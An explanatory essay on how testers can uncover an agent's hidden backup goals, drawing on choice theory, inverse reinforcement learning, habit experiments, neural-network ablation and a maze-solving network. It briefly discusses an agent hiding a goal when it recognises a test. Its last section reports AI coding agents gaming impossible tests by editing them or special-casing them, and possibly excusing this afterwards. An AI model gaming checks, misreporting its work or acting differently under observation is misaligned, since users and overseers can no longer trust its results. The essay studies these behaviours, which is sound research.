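Each removal depends on the result of the previous one. A tester who had to choose all the sets of customers in advance would need many more tests. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, studies what an experimenter can learn from someone's choices across a series of menus. If two rankings differ only in the order of the bottom two items, only a menu containing just those two can tell them apart, because the person would choose any other item over both. An experimenter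 who does not know which items are at the bottom therefore has to include every pair, or *n*(*n* - 1)/2 menus. For five customers, this is 10 menus compared with 4 removals, and for ten customers it is 45 compared with 9.

Neither method is enough if the backup goal that takes over depends on exactly which outcomes the tester has blocked. A courier might go to Ben when only Ada is away, but to Dora when Ada and Cleo are both away, even though Ben is still at home. The backup goals may then have no single order, and the tester may have to try every set of available customers. With *n* customers there are 2ⁿ - 1 nonempty sets, or 31 for five customers and 1,023 for ten.

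*Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) describes choices in which one preference governs large menus and another governs small ones, as when a parent chooses if there are many options and a child chooses if there are few. As the menu shrinks, control can pass from the first preference to the second only once. An agent like this might follow one set of priorities when most of its options are open and another when few remain, so a tester would have to look for the point where its priorities change.

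### Removing what the agent does not want

*Property alpha* separates a fixed order from these other cases. It requires that an agent that chooses an option from a set also choose that option from every smaller set that contains it. Removing a customer the courier was not going to serve should therefore leave its destination unchanged. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) credits Amartya Sen with proving in 1971 that, if an agent picks one option from each set, its choices fit a preference order if and only if they satisfy property alpha. The paper uses this result to define rational choice.

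Successive removals cannot reveal a violation of property alpha, because the tester always removes the customer the robot was about to serve. Suppose the robot chooses Ada from Ada, Ben and Cleo, and chooses Ben once Ada is gone. These choices fit a fixed order, but the robot might still go to Cleo if only Ben were away. To check for a violation, the tester has to remove Ben while Ada stays, then put Ben back and remove Cleo. With more customers, a few such checks can catch an obvious violation, but the tester would have to try every set of customers to rule one out.

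People violate the condition for ordinary reasons. In the Encyclopedia's example, Erna, a dinner guest, turns down an apple because it is the last piece of fruit, but would take it if there were also an orange. In a classic example by Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, perhaps because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen. Removing an option can also give an agent information about the options that remain. If Ada is away because the whole street has gone to a festival, the courier may conclude that Ben is out too.

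Some backup goals violate property alpha by their nature. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe a person who does the most moral thing available unless it would be too harmful to their own interests, in which case they give up on morality and do whatever suits them best. Suppose a charity invites this person to give all their savings, a tenth of them or nothing, and they will not accept a personal score below 4:

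| Option | Moral score | Personal score |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything | 3 | 2 |
| Give a tenth | 2 | 5 |
| Give nothing | 1 | 8 |

The most moral option is to give everything, but its personal score is too low, so the person turns to self-interest and gives nothing. If the charity stops asking for everything, the most moral option left is to give a tenth. That is acceptable, so they do it. Removing an option they had rejected changes what they do. A tester who saw only the first choice would think the person cared only about themselves.

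Kalai and colleagues contrast this with a "twin" procedure that never violates the condition, in which the person turns to self-interest only when even the most moral option is not moral enough. A single ranking can represent this procedure, with all the sufficiently moral options at the top in order of morality and the rest below in order of self-interest. The courier's backup is similar because it takes over when there is nothing more to gain from the first goal. A backup that takes over because pursuing the first goal would sacrifice too much on some other measure can instead behave like the donor. For such an agent, the tester has to remove rejected options as well as chosen ones.

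Kalai and colleagues show that any pattern of choices can be explained by supposing that the agent has another goal whenever a result is odd. If each choice only has to be the best according to one of several rankings, *N* - 1 rankings are enough to fit any pattern of choices among *N* options, and as *N* grows, almost all patterns need that many. An explanation in terms of two goals is therefore informative only if a great many possible results would have contradicted it.

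Whether Erna has violated property alpha also depends on what counts as the same option. She has not if taking the last apple and taking one of several pieces of fruit are different options. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. This limits property alpha's use as a test, because the tester has to decide in advance which differences between outcomes could matter to the agent. Otherwise, a finer description could always make the choices consistent.

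### Recovering values as well as the order

Removals show which goal comes next but not how much it matters. Amin and Singh, whose experimenter learns an agent's rewards by rearranging its maze, give a method that recovers the values too. It has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the places in the maze and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. This eliminates half the candidates for the best place at each round, so about seven rounds are enough for a hundred places. The same procedure finds the worst place.
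2. For each remaining place, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best place or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent, and the odds at that point give the place's value.

For the courier, the second stage means finding how likely it must be that Ada is home before the robot prefers her to Ben. The method requires a very powerful experimenter, who may have to send the agent from any part of the maze to any other in one step. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a limited collection of environments. Even by trying them all, this experimenter cannot distinguish two sets of rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every one.

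Without an intervention, a backup goal is completely hidden only if the agent always makes the best choice. Suppose the split-road courier instead chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to half its value, a standard model of imperfect choice. It then goes to Ada on about 87% of normal days, goes to Ben on 12% and stays at home on 1%. A tester who knows the formula can work out from the ratio of 12 to 1, without blocking Ada, that serving Ben is worth 2 × ln 12, or about 5, more than staying at home.

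Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents of this kind that make many decisions in succession. Even an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action cannot determine its rewards from a single environment. With 100 places and 4 actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find but only 300 independent frequencies, because the four frequencies in each place add up to 1. The remaining 100 unknowns are how much the agent values being in each place. The agent may favor an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the frequencies do not separate the two.

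A second environment can separate them, because the same action then leads somewhere else. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine all the rewards, up to a constant added to each, if the environments differ enough. Two agents with the same rewards but different degrees of patience can also be enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test of whether the environments differ enough, which an experimenter can calculate beforehand from how each action changes the agent's situation. The choice of environments matters even when there are few. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a reward learned in one grid also works in a second, but a reward learned in the second may fail in the first.

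The latest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), presents an efficient method for choosing environments. The method first runs through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The loss from acting on the estimated rewards falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rounds, however many environments are available. In experiments, the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods did. A tester looking for backup goals could do the same, trying each block once and then concentrating on the combinations whose results are hardest to predict.

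Some things remain unknown however many environments the tester tries:

- The rewards of an agent that always chooses the best option have no fixed scale or zero point. Cao and colleagues can recover the scale only because they assume that they know how random the agent's choices are.
- An agent that is indifferent to everything might happen to behave just like the courier. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule this out.
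- If something changes in a way that neither the agent nor anything else in the situation can affect, such as the weather, Rolland and colleagues prove that the full rewards cannot be recovered. A robot that valued sunshine for its own sake would make the same deliveries as one that did not.
- Events that never occur reveal nothing about their value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this precise for a single fixed environment. If one customer's gate is locked in every test, serving that customer could be worth anything to the robot.

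Only the locked gate matters much for backup goals, because in the other three cases the agent either keeps the same priorities among the outcomes it can affect or, if it is indifferent, has none. All these results depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues that preferring the simplest explanation cannot replace those assumptions.

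### When a block does not work as intended

A block can fail in several ways, and each needs its own check. The simplest failure is that the agent does not believe it. Suppose a robot that wants only to serve Ada hears that she is away but thinks the message is wrong. It goes north, and the tester wrongly concludes that it has a backup goal. Guaranteeing Ben's parcel as well will reveal the tester's error, because the robot will still go north, whereas the courier would stay at home. But the tester will not yet know whether the robot disbelieved the message or had some other reason to go north. To find out, the tester can add a separate decision that depends only on where Ada is, such as whether to send a letter to her house or to her holiday address.

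The agent may instead believe that its first goal is blocked but expect the block to end. Suppose the courier robot can postpone its trip until tomorrow, a day's delay subtracts 1 from the trip's value, and Ben will still be at home. If *q* is the probability that Ada will be back, waiting is worth 9*q* + 5(1 - *q*) - 1 = 4 + 4*q*, and going to Ben today is worth 5. The robot waits whenever *q* is above 0.25, and a tester who watched for only one day would think it had no backup goal. To check, the tester can repeat the test with a longer block or tell the robot that Ada has moved abroad. A robot that was only waiting will then go to Ben, while one with no backup goal will still stay at home.

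Backup goals are harder to reveal when the agent recognises the test. If the robot courier suspects that the tester will delete any goal that competes with serving Ada, it has a reason to stay at home during the test even though it would normally go to Ben. Ward and colleagues assume a shared view of the situation, but here the robot takes the test and its consequences into account and the tester does not. One check is to vary the signs that a test is under way while keeping the same customers in and out of reach. Another is to compare staged absences with real ones, such as Ada's holidays. If the robot serves Ben only during the real ones, it is probably responding to the test. Real absences are less controlled, though, because Ada may go on holiday when the roads are busy or when half the street is away, and either could change what the robot does.

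Finally, the block may create the goal that it seems to reveal. The Encyclopedia describes a view that people do not always have an overall preference before they have to choose. Instead, they construct one when choosing, and how the choice is presented affects the result. On this view, someone who has lost their first choice may only then decide what they want instead.

Three comparisons help to tell a revealed goal from a new one:

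- *Different ways of blocking the same outcome.* Ada could be away, her gate could be locked, or she could refuse the parcel. If the robot goes to Ben in all three cases, its choice probably does not depend on how the tester presented the block.
- *A sham block.* The tester creates the same disturbance but leaves Ada within reach, for example by closing the usual road to her house when there is another one just as short. If the robot now goes to Ben, the disturbance has sent it there, not the loss of Ada.
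- *Lifting the block.* If the robot returns to Ada when she comes home and goes to Ben again the next time she is away, it has a stable pattern of priorities. If it goes on serving Ben after her return, the block may have given it a new goal or changed its old ones.

Passing all three checks doesn't prove that the robot had already stored the goal of serving Ben, since a robot with only a general instruction not to waste parcels could pass them too. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to examine the program or vary which action would follow from the general instruction.

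### One agent in sequence or fresh copies

When a tester lifts a block and imposes it again, the same agent goes through several tests, and the earlier tests may affect the later ones. Suppose the split-road courier has to set out without knowing whether Ada is at home, and estimates the probability from its records. She was in on all of the last 20 days. If the tester then keeps her away for 14 days, the estimate falls to 20/34, or about 0.59. The courier prefers Ben when the estimate is below 0.6, so it will go south even on the first day after the tests end. The tester might conclude that serving Ben had always been the courier's first priority.

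With software, the tester can avoid this by saving a copy of the agent before the first test and starting each test from that copy. Ward and colleagues implicitly assume something similar in their behavioural definition of intention. They represent an agent as a *policy oracle*, which gives one policy for each possible intervention, so the result of one test cannot depend on earlier tests. An agent restored from a saved copy before each test fits this description much better than a robot that remembers earlier tests.

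Copies also make it possible to run all the tests at once, but then the tester can't choose each removal based on the last result, so ten outcomes would require 45 copies instead of nine. Running all 45 at once may still be better if copies are easy to make and time is short. Either way, if the agent chooses partly at random, each test requires several copies.

Fresh copies are not always the right comparison. A tester who uses timing to find out whether the agent was already working on a backup has to let each copy start planning normally before blocking Ada. Some backup goals may also appear only after repeated failure, so resetting the agent after every test would keep them hidden.

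People cannot be copied, so researchers have to assign people to different tests at random or give each person the tests in a different order. Random assignment shows how many people in a group turn to a second goal, but not whether a particular person would have stopped if that goal had been guaranteed. Giving the same person several tests can show this, provided that the earlier tests have not changed what the person wants.

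### Why something may still be in reserve

When the tester blocks both Ada and Ben, the courier stays at home, but it may still have other goals. It would not make the trip for a delivery worth less than the effort, so the tester would not detect a customer worth 0.5 without making the trip easier. There might also be a customer whom the courier would serve only if Ada and Ben had both been away for a week.

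The same argument applies however many tests the tester runs. For any finite list of tests that the courier has completed, there could be a second robot with the same program plus one extra instruction that applies only in a situation not on the list. The two robots would behave identically in every test, but only one would have the extra backup goal. The argument fails only if the list covers every situation that could make a difference, which is possible in a small, closed world. With five customers, nothing else of value and no effects of timing or history, there are only 31 sets of available customers to test. Outside such a world, the tester cannot know that the list of possible outcomes is complete.

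Assumptions about the agent can partly replace the missing tests. *Preference Identification* (2018) shows that preferences estimated from increasingly large finite experiments converge on a person's true preferences if these have enough structure, for example if the person always prefers more of a good to less. A result from one part of the range is then evidence about nearby parts. Such an assumption excludes a backup goal with its own trigger, since an agent with that goal may behave smoothly everywhere else and then do something quite different when the trigger occurs.

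Random sampling gives weaker assurance but doesn't assume any such structure. If a tester draws 300 situations at random and no new goal appears in any of them, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 situations of that kind would bring one out. If 1 in 100 did, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assurance covers only the kinds of situation the tester knew how to sample, and a goal held in reserve for an emergency may matter even if only one situation brings it out.

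## Experiments in which removing one target brought out another

We designed the courier to have a backup goal, so we can check each test's result against the design. Nobody can do this with a rat, a person or a trained neural network, but several experiments have removed what such an agent seemed to be pursuing, or made it worthless, and recorded what the agent did next.

An agent's behaviour may continue after an intervention because of something other than a backup goal. The agent may have a backup plan, such as the canal path to Ada's door, or a *backup component*, a part that takes over another part's job, as a spare motor might keep the courier's wheels turning. Of the three, only a backup goal makes the agent pursue a different outcome.

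### When a reward loses its value

Psychologists often use *outcome devaluation* to test what a behaviour is aimed at. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it wants no more and gives it the lever again. If the rat presses less, it was pressing for the pellets. If it presses just as much, psychologists usually conclude that pressing has become a *habit*, which the sight of the lever triggers whatever the result.

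A second test, *contingency degradation*, changes how much the behaviour affects the outcome. For example, the experimenter may deliver pellets whether or not the rat presses. This is close to a guarantee test. Devaluation is more like a blocking test, because pressing can no longer get the rat anything it wants.

A devaluation test can therefore fail in the same way as a blocking test. Suppose a delivery to Ada becomes worth 0 to the robot instead of 10. A trip to her is then worth -1 and a trip to Ben is worth 5, so in the same-road version the robot still goes north. A psychologist who saw only which road the robot took would call the trip a habit, although the robot had worked out that it was the best option.

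In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues argue that psychologists may have overestimated the evidence for habits in people for this sort of reason. They accept the two tests only if the tests are sensitive enough and target the outcomes that might control the behaviour. For example, someone who keeps pressing a button after losing her appetite for sweets may be pressing to please the experimenter.

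That explanation covers two cases. She may have wanted to please the experimenter all along, just as Louis wanted both deaths, or she may have started to care about this only when the sweets lost their appeal. Devaluing the sweets gives the same result in both cases. The experimenter could tell these cases apart by giving her the sweets whether or not she presses, while she still wants them. She will keep pressing if she was already doing it partly to please the experimenter, but will stop if pleasing the experimenter matters to her only when there are no sweets worth having.

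Sensitivity is a problem because pressing a button takes almost no effort, so a person gains little by stopping. Participants may also forget which reward has lost its value, or not bother to keep track. They would then keep pressing, like a courier that had missed the message about Ada.

If surviving behaviour were a habit, longer training should produce more of it. Five experiments in people tested for this effect using variants of four published methods, and none showed it. Either the extra training did not strengthen any habits or the tests could not detect the difference.

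The wider dispute about habits continues. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022) reject a strict division between completely goal-directed behaviour and behaviour that goals cannot affect, and ask when goal-directed and habitual control each operate and how they interact. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) reply that Wood and colleagues use the word "habit" ambiguously. Whoever is right, devaluing one reward can show only that the behaviour did not depend on that reward. To find a backup goal, an experimenter would have to identify a second outcome and test it too.

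### A backup goal that weakens the first

A backup goal may also affect behaviour before it takes over. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, studied people who had thought about what to do if they failed. They define a backup plan as a plan for reaching a new goal that serves the same broader purpose as the first. A doctoral student who wants an academic job might plan to apply to Google if she does not get one, because either job would give her an income. A backup plan in this sense is therefore closer to a backup goal than to another route to the first goal. In their survey of 120 adults at an American train station, 48% said they had made such a plan for a goal they were pursuing.

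In each of four experiments, participants unscrambled sentences and could earn a small reward for doing well. Before starting, one group had to think about what they could do if they did not get the reward, while a control group went straight to the task.

| Reward | Participants | What the backup group thought about | Sentences solved, backup group | Sentences solved, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
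| A free snack | 160 | Finding free food on campus | 4.21 | 4.48 |
| Skipping a five-minute study | 119 | Saving five minutes another way | 6.67 | 7.23 |
| Skipping a five-minute study | 368 | Saving five minutes another way | 6.80 | 7.14 |
| An extra $1 | 134 | Saving $1 another way | 2.38 | 3.32 |

The backup group did worse every time. The two middle experiments each had a third group to rule out other explanations. In one, people who were told about easy ways to save five minutes, but not asked to plan anything, solved 7.18 sentences. In the other, people who listed what they might do with five spare minutes, which should have been about as tiring as making a backup plan, solved 7.12. Both groups did about as well as the controls.

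In the last experiment, the backup group also said they wanted the dollar less, which accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the difference in performance. They did not report being more distracted. Shin and Milkman suggest that people with a backup plan expect failure to hurt less, so they care less about succeeding.

An agent without emotions might also try less hard when it has a backup goal. Suppose serving Ada is worth 10 to the robot courier, but it is unsure whether it will reach her before she goes out. Driving faster would raise its chances by 10 percentage points but subtract 0.5 from its total value. If it has no backup goal, the better chance is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it drives faster. If it can still serve Ben for 6 after missing Ada, reaching her is worth only 4 more than missing her. The better chance is then worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so it keeps to its usual speed.

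This calculation does not explain why the people who heard about easy ways to save five minutes worked as hard as the controls, even though they had much the same alternatives as the backup group. In people, thinking a backup through seems to matter more than having one available.

The evidence is not very strong. In the first three experiments, the backup group solved only 5% to 8% fewer sentences than the controls, and four of the six comparisons across the experiments barely reached statistical significance. The participants had made their plans minutes earlier, at the experimenters' request, so the results may not apply to backup goals people have had for years. The experimenters measured effort on the first goal but did not test whether people would turn to their backups after losing the reward.

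Still, the experiments suggest another way to look for a backup goal. Blocking Ben on a normal day did not change which road the courier took. But if an agent adjusts its effort, taking away its backup may make it try harder for its first goal, which would let a tester detect the backup without blocking the first goal. The direction of the change might also help distinguish a backup goal from a second way of reaching the same goal. In an additional study, Shin and Milkman found that having a second way of reaching a goal increased people's commitment to it, while having a backup goal reduced their desire for the first goal. The method would work only where effort affects the outcome, so it would not work for someone hoping to win a lottery.

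### Backup components in a language model

Researchers can remove part of a neural network and see what the rest does. This is called *ablation*. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ablated parts of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it sentences with the last word missing. In one, Mary and John are at a shop and John gives someone a drink, so the missing word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

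Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 *attention heads*, small units that move information from one part of a text to another. Three of them, the name mover heads, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. But when they knocked out all three, the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference between the two names' scores, fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the eight with the most influence after the knockout became known as *backup name mover heads*. Before the knockout, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly followed the name of the person giving the drink.

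These are backup components. The model produced "Mary" both before and after the knockout, so nothing suggests that it switched to a different outcome.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this preemption. While the first component is active, it triggers something that cancels the backup's effect. When researchers remove the first component, the backup produces the output instead. Mueller thinks preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, because researchers can remove the components they have found and check whether others begin to affect the output.

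Mueller also says that simple ablations would find the first component but not its backup. Whether this is true depends on what the researcher measures. If the backup takes over completely, removing the first component leaves the final answer unchanged, just as removing Ada left the courier's road unchanged. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by another method, *path patching*. They changed each head's direct contribution to the answer while leaving the other attention heads as they were, so the backups could not compensate. This is the method of holding Billy's miss fixed. It is easy to use in a neural network because researchers can set any value.

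To find backup heads reliably, researchers have to remove the name movers first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of ranking the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers. The first ranks heads by the effect of removing each one alone from the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head then ranks above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The second ranks heads by how much their importance grows after the name movers are removed, which raises the figure to 94%. For the same reason, the courier's tester had to block Ada before testing for Ben.

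Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the full model and from a version that had only the 26 heads working. Checking every combination of the 26 would have taken about 67 million knockouts (2²⁶), so they searched for combinations likely to make the two behave differently. In the worst case, the two differed in their preference for the right name by 87% of the full model's original preference, so the full model must have had parts beyond the 26 heads that could do the job.

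Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout may encourage backups, but it is evidently not necessary for them.

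### Standby parts or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that seem to step in as backups are generally active all along, and that many of them work against the model's answer. When the main part weakens, these parts oppose the answer less, so it is weakened less than one would expect.

A driver going downhill with a foot on the brake eases off when the slope becomes gentler, so the car keeps its speed. Someone who saw only the slope and the speed might think a second engine had started.

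Removing a part completely cannot distinguish these explanations, because it shows what happens at only one signal strength. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength in small steps. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. They set the signal from those neurons to a value λ. At λ = 1 the signal was normal, at λ = 0 it favoured neither answer, and at λ = -1 it was what the opposite statement would have produced.

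A standby part should stay at its resting level until the signal falls far enough, and then switch on. Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that each part contributes

own + γλ

to the right answer, where "own" and γ are fixed numbers for that part. If γ is negative, the part is a *counterweight*. Suppose, for example, that own is 1 and γ is -2. The part contributes -1 when the signal is normal, so it opposes the answer. It contributes 0 at λ = 0.5, 1 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = -1. It responds to the first small reduction in the signal, and there is no point at which it switches on.

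Of the 81 parts that the main neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably to changes in the signal. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved in the same direction as the signal. Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at other strengths well. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

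This is good evidence that much of what looked like preemption was something else. A counterweight opposes the answer it later seems to rescue, whereas a preempted backup like assassin B does nothing to protect the dictator while A is shooting. However, three of the ten heads did not fit, most of the results come from a single task, and the straight line holds only while the signal stays within its normal range, so some components may still be true backups.

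Small steps are useful for testing goals too, as they were for telling the courier with a single ranking from the one that switches.

### A second rhyme

Language models can also have a second candidate ready for what to write next. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit's. The experimenters found that *features* for "rabbit", patterns of internal activity that correspond to that idea, were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a different second line, ending in "habit".

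Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, so the model did not have to start looking for "habit" after "rabbit" was removed. In this respect it was more like the couriers that plan both trips than the courier that works down a list and never gets as far as Ben. But the experiment does not show whether the model was still working out "habit" when "rabbit" won, as in a race, or had already finished working it out and ranked it lower.

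"Habit" is most naturally described as a backup plan, because the model had to write a couplet that rhymed and made sense, and either "rabbit" or "habit" would do. "Habit" could be called a backup goal if the model's goal was to end on "rabbit", but the instruction didn't ask for a particular word.

The experimenters found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also usually suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger intervention than removing it. This pushes the model away from "rabbit" and may favour other words more than removing the "rabbit" feature would.

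The experimenters also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, sometimes spoiling the rhyme. This confirms that a planned word can guide a whole line, but it is not evidence of a backup, because the experimenters supplied the new target.

Later studies extended the work to other models. *What’s the plan?* (2026) found that adjusting internal activity could change the rhyme in many models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme in advance, but that even the large ones seldom plan far ahead.

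In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could work out the coming rhyme in three families of models from the activity at the end of the previous line. But when they replaced that activity, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it. The other models had information about the rhyme at that point but did not use it from there. These results do not necessarily contradict those of *What's the plan?*, since an artificial push might affect a model even at a place it does not normally rely on.

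Evidence that a model represents a second word is therefore not enough to show that the word is a backup. The better evidence in the carrot poem is that the line ended in "habit" once "rabbit" was removed.

### Cheese or the corner

In an earlier experiment, the researchers who trained the CoinRun agent trained a network to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When they later separated the two targets by putting the cheese away from the top-right corner, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

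*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. Predictions that used the cheese's distance from the corner and from the fork in the path were right 82.4% of the time. The network's choice was therefore not random, and it was more likely to go to cheese that was close by.

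Mini and colleagues then left the cheese in the maze but tried to remove its effect on the network's internal activity. They recorded the activity with and without cheese and subtracted the difference. In a test on 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese. It often behaved as if there were no cheese, and when no cheese was nearby, it usually headed towards the corner.

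The cheese and the corner are different outcomes, so this comes closer to a backup goal than the attention heads or the rhymes do. But a strict backup goal would take over only when the network could no longer reach the cheese, and the network often passed up cheese it could have reached. Two other explanations fit better. The corner may have been the network's ordinary destination, with nearby cheese acting as a cue that drew it aside. Or both may have attracted the network at once, and it followed the stronger attraction.

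Removing the network's attraction to the corner might have helped to decide between these explanations, but Mini and colleagues did not manage to remove it. They found a pattern of activity that, when added, made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. They may not have found everything that drew the network to the corner, so the experiment does not show what the network would do without that attraction.

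Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the cheese's position, and changing a single value in one channel, out of 32,768 values in the layer, could send the network somewhere else. But moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all eleven channels, so other parts were probably tracking the cheese too. If a tester tries to remove a goal from inside a network and the behaviour continues, the cause may be a copy of the same goal that the tester missed.

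### Tests that contradict the task

A programmer who asks an AI agent to write software describes what the code should do and supplies tests to check it. Correct code usually passes the tests, so an agent that wants to do the task and an agent that only wants to pass the tests may behave identically.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated passing the tests from following the written task by changing the tests so that no correct solution could pass. In some tasks they altered one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and point out any flaws they found. An agent that passed anyway must have departed from the written task, and the researchers counted this as cheating.

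OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of 349 tasks in large existing programs when one of the answers expected by the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on 2.9% of 103 shorter, self-contained problems that also had one wrong expected answer. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a particular test or gave a different answer the second time it ran. One solution created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text.

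The agent could do the written task or pass the tests, but not both. In the large programs, GPT-5 usually passed the tests. This does not show that passing the tests was a backup goal, because GPT-5 could still have done the written task by writing correct code, leaving the tests failing and explaining why.

If an agent was trying to pass the tests from the start, cheating was only its backup plan for when honest work failed. Some evidence supports this. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit more than once and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks in large programs rose from 33% to 38%.

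The instructions and the available options made much more difference:

| Change | Tasks with contradictory tests | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, including to stop if the tests were flawed | Self-contained problems | From 92% to 1% | From over 85% to 33% |
| An option to end the task and ask for human help | Large programs | From 54% to 9% | From 49% to 12% |

Instructions to pass the tests did not cause the high rates. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, cheated more than 85% of the time under both of the two loosest sets of instructions. One set told the agent to pass all the tests, and the other did not mention passing them.

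GPT-5 rarely cheated when it could ask for help, but it cheated on more than half of the tasks when it couldn't. This is the best evidence here of a backup option. On many of the tasks, it seems to have preferred asking for help to cheating, and cheating to leaving the tests failing. Removing its first choice led it to its second, just as removing Ada sent the courier to Ben.

Another explanation is possible, because the new option came with an instruction to look out for errors in the task, and using it ended the task at once. The instruction may have changed the model's interpretation of what its users wanted, or the model may have tended to choose whatever let it finish. An experimenter could check by giving the same instruction but making the agent continue after asking for help. The option also had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, so the ranking may not hold for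 all models.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but this is weak evidence about what the agents were pursuing, because an agent that cannot see a test cannot tailor its code to it, even if passing is its goal.

Some of the cheating may also have been confusion. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated settings in a program, but a faulty test required the old setting to take priority over the new one. The model wrote code that passed the test and explained that the program should stay compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented this as an excuse or misunderstood the task. If it misunderstood, it may have believed it was doing what the programmer had asked, and its code would not show that it ranked passing the tests above doing the task.
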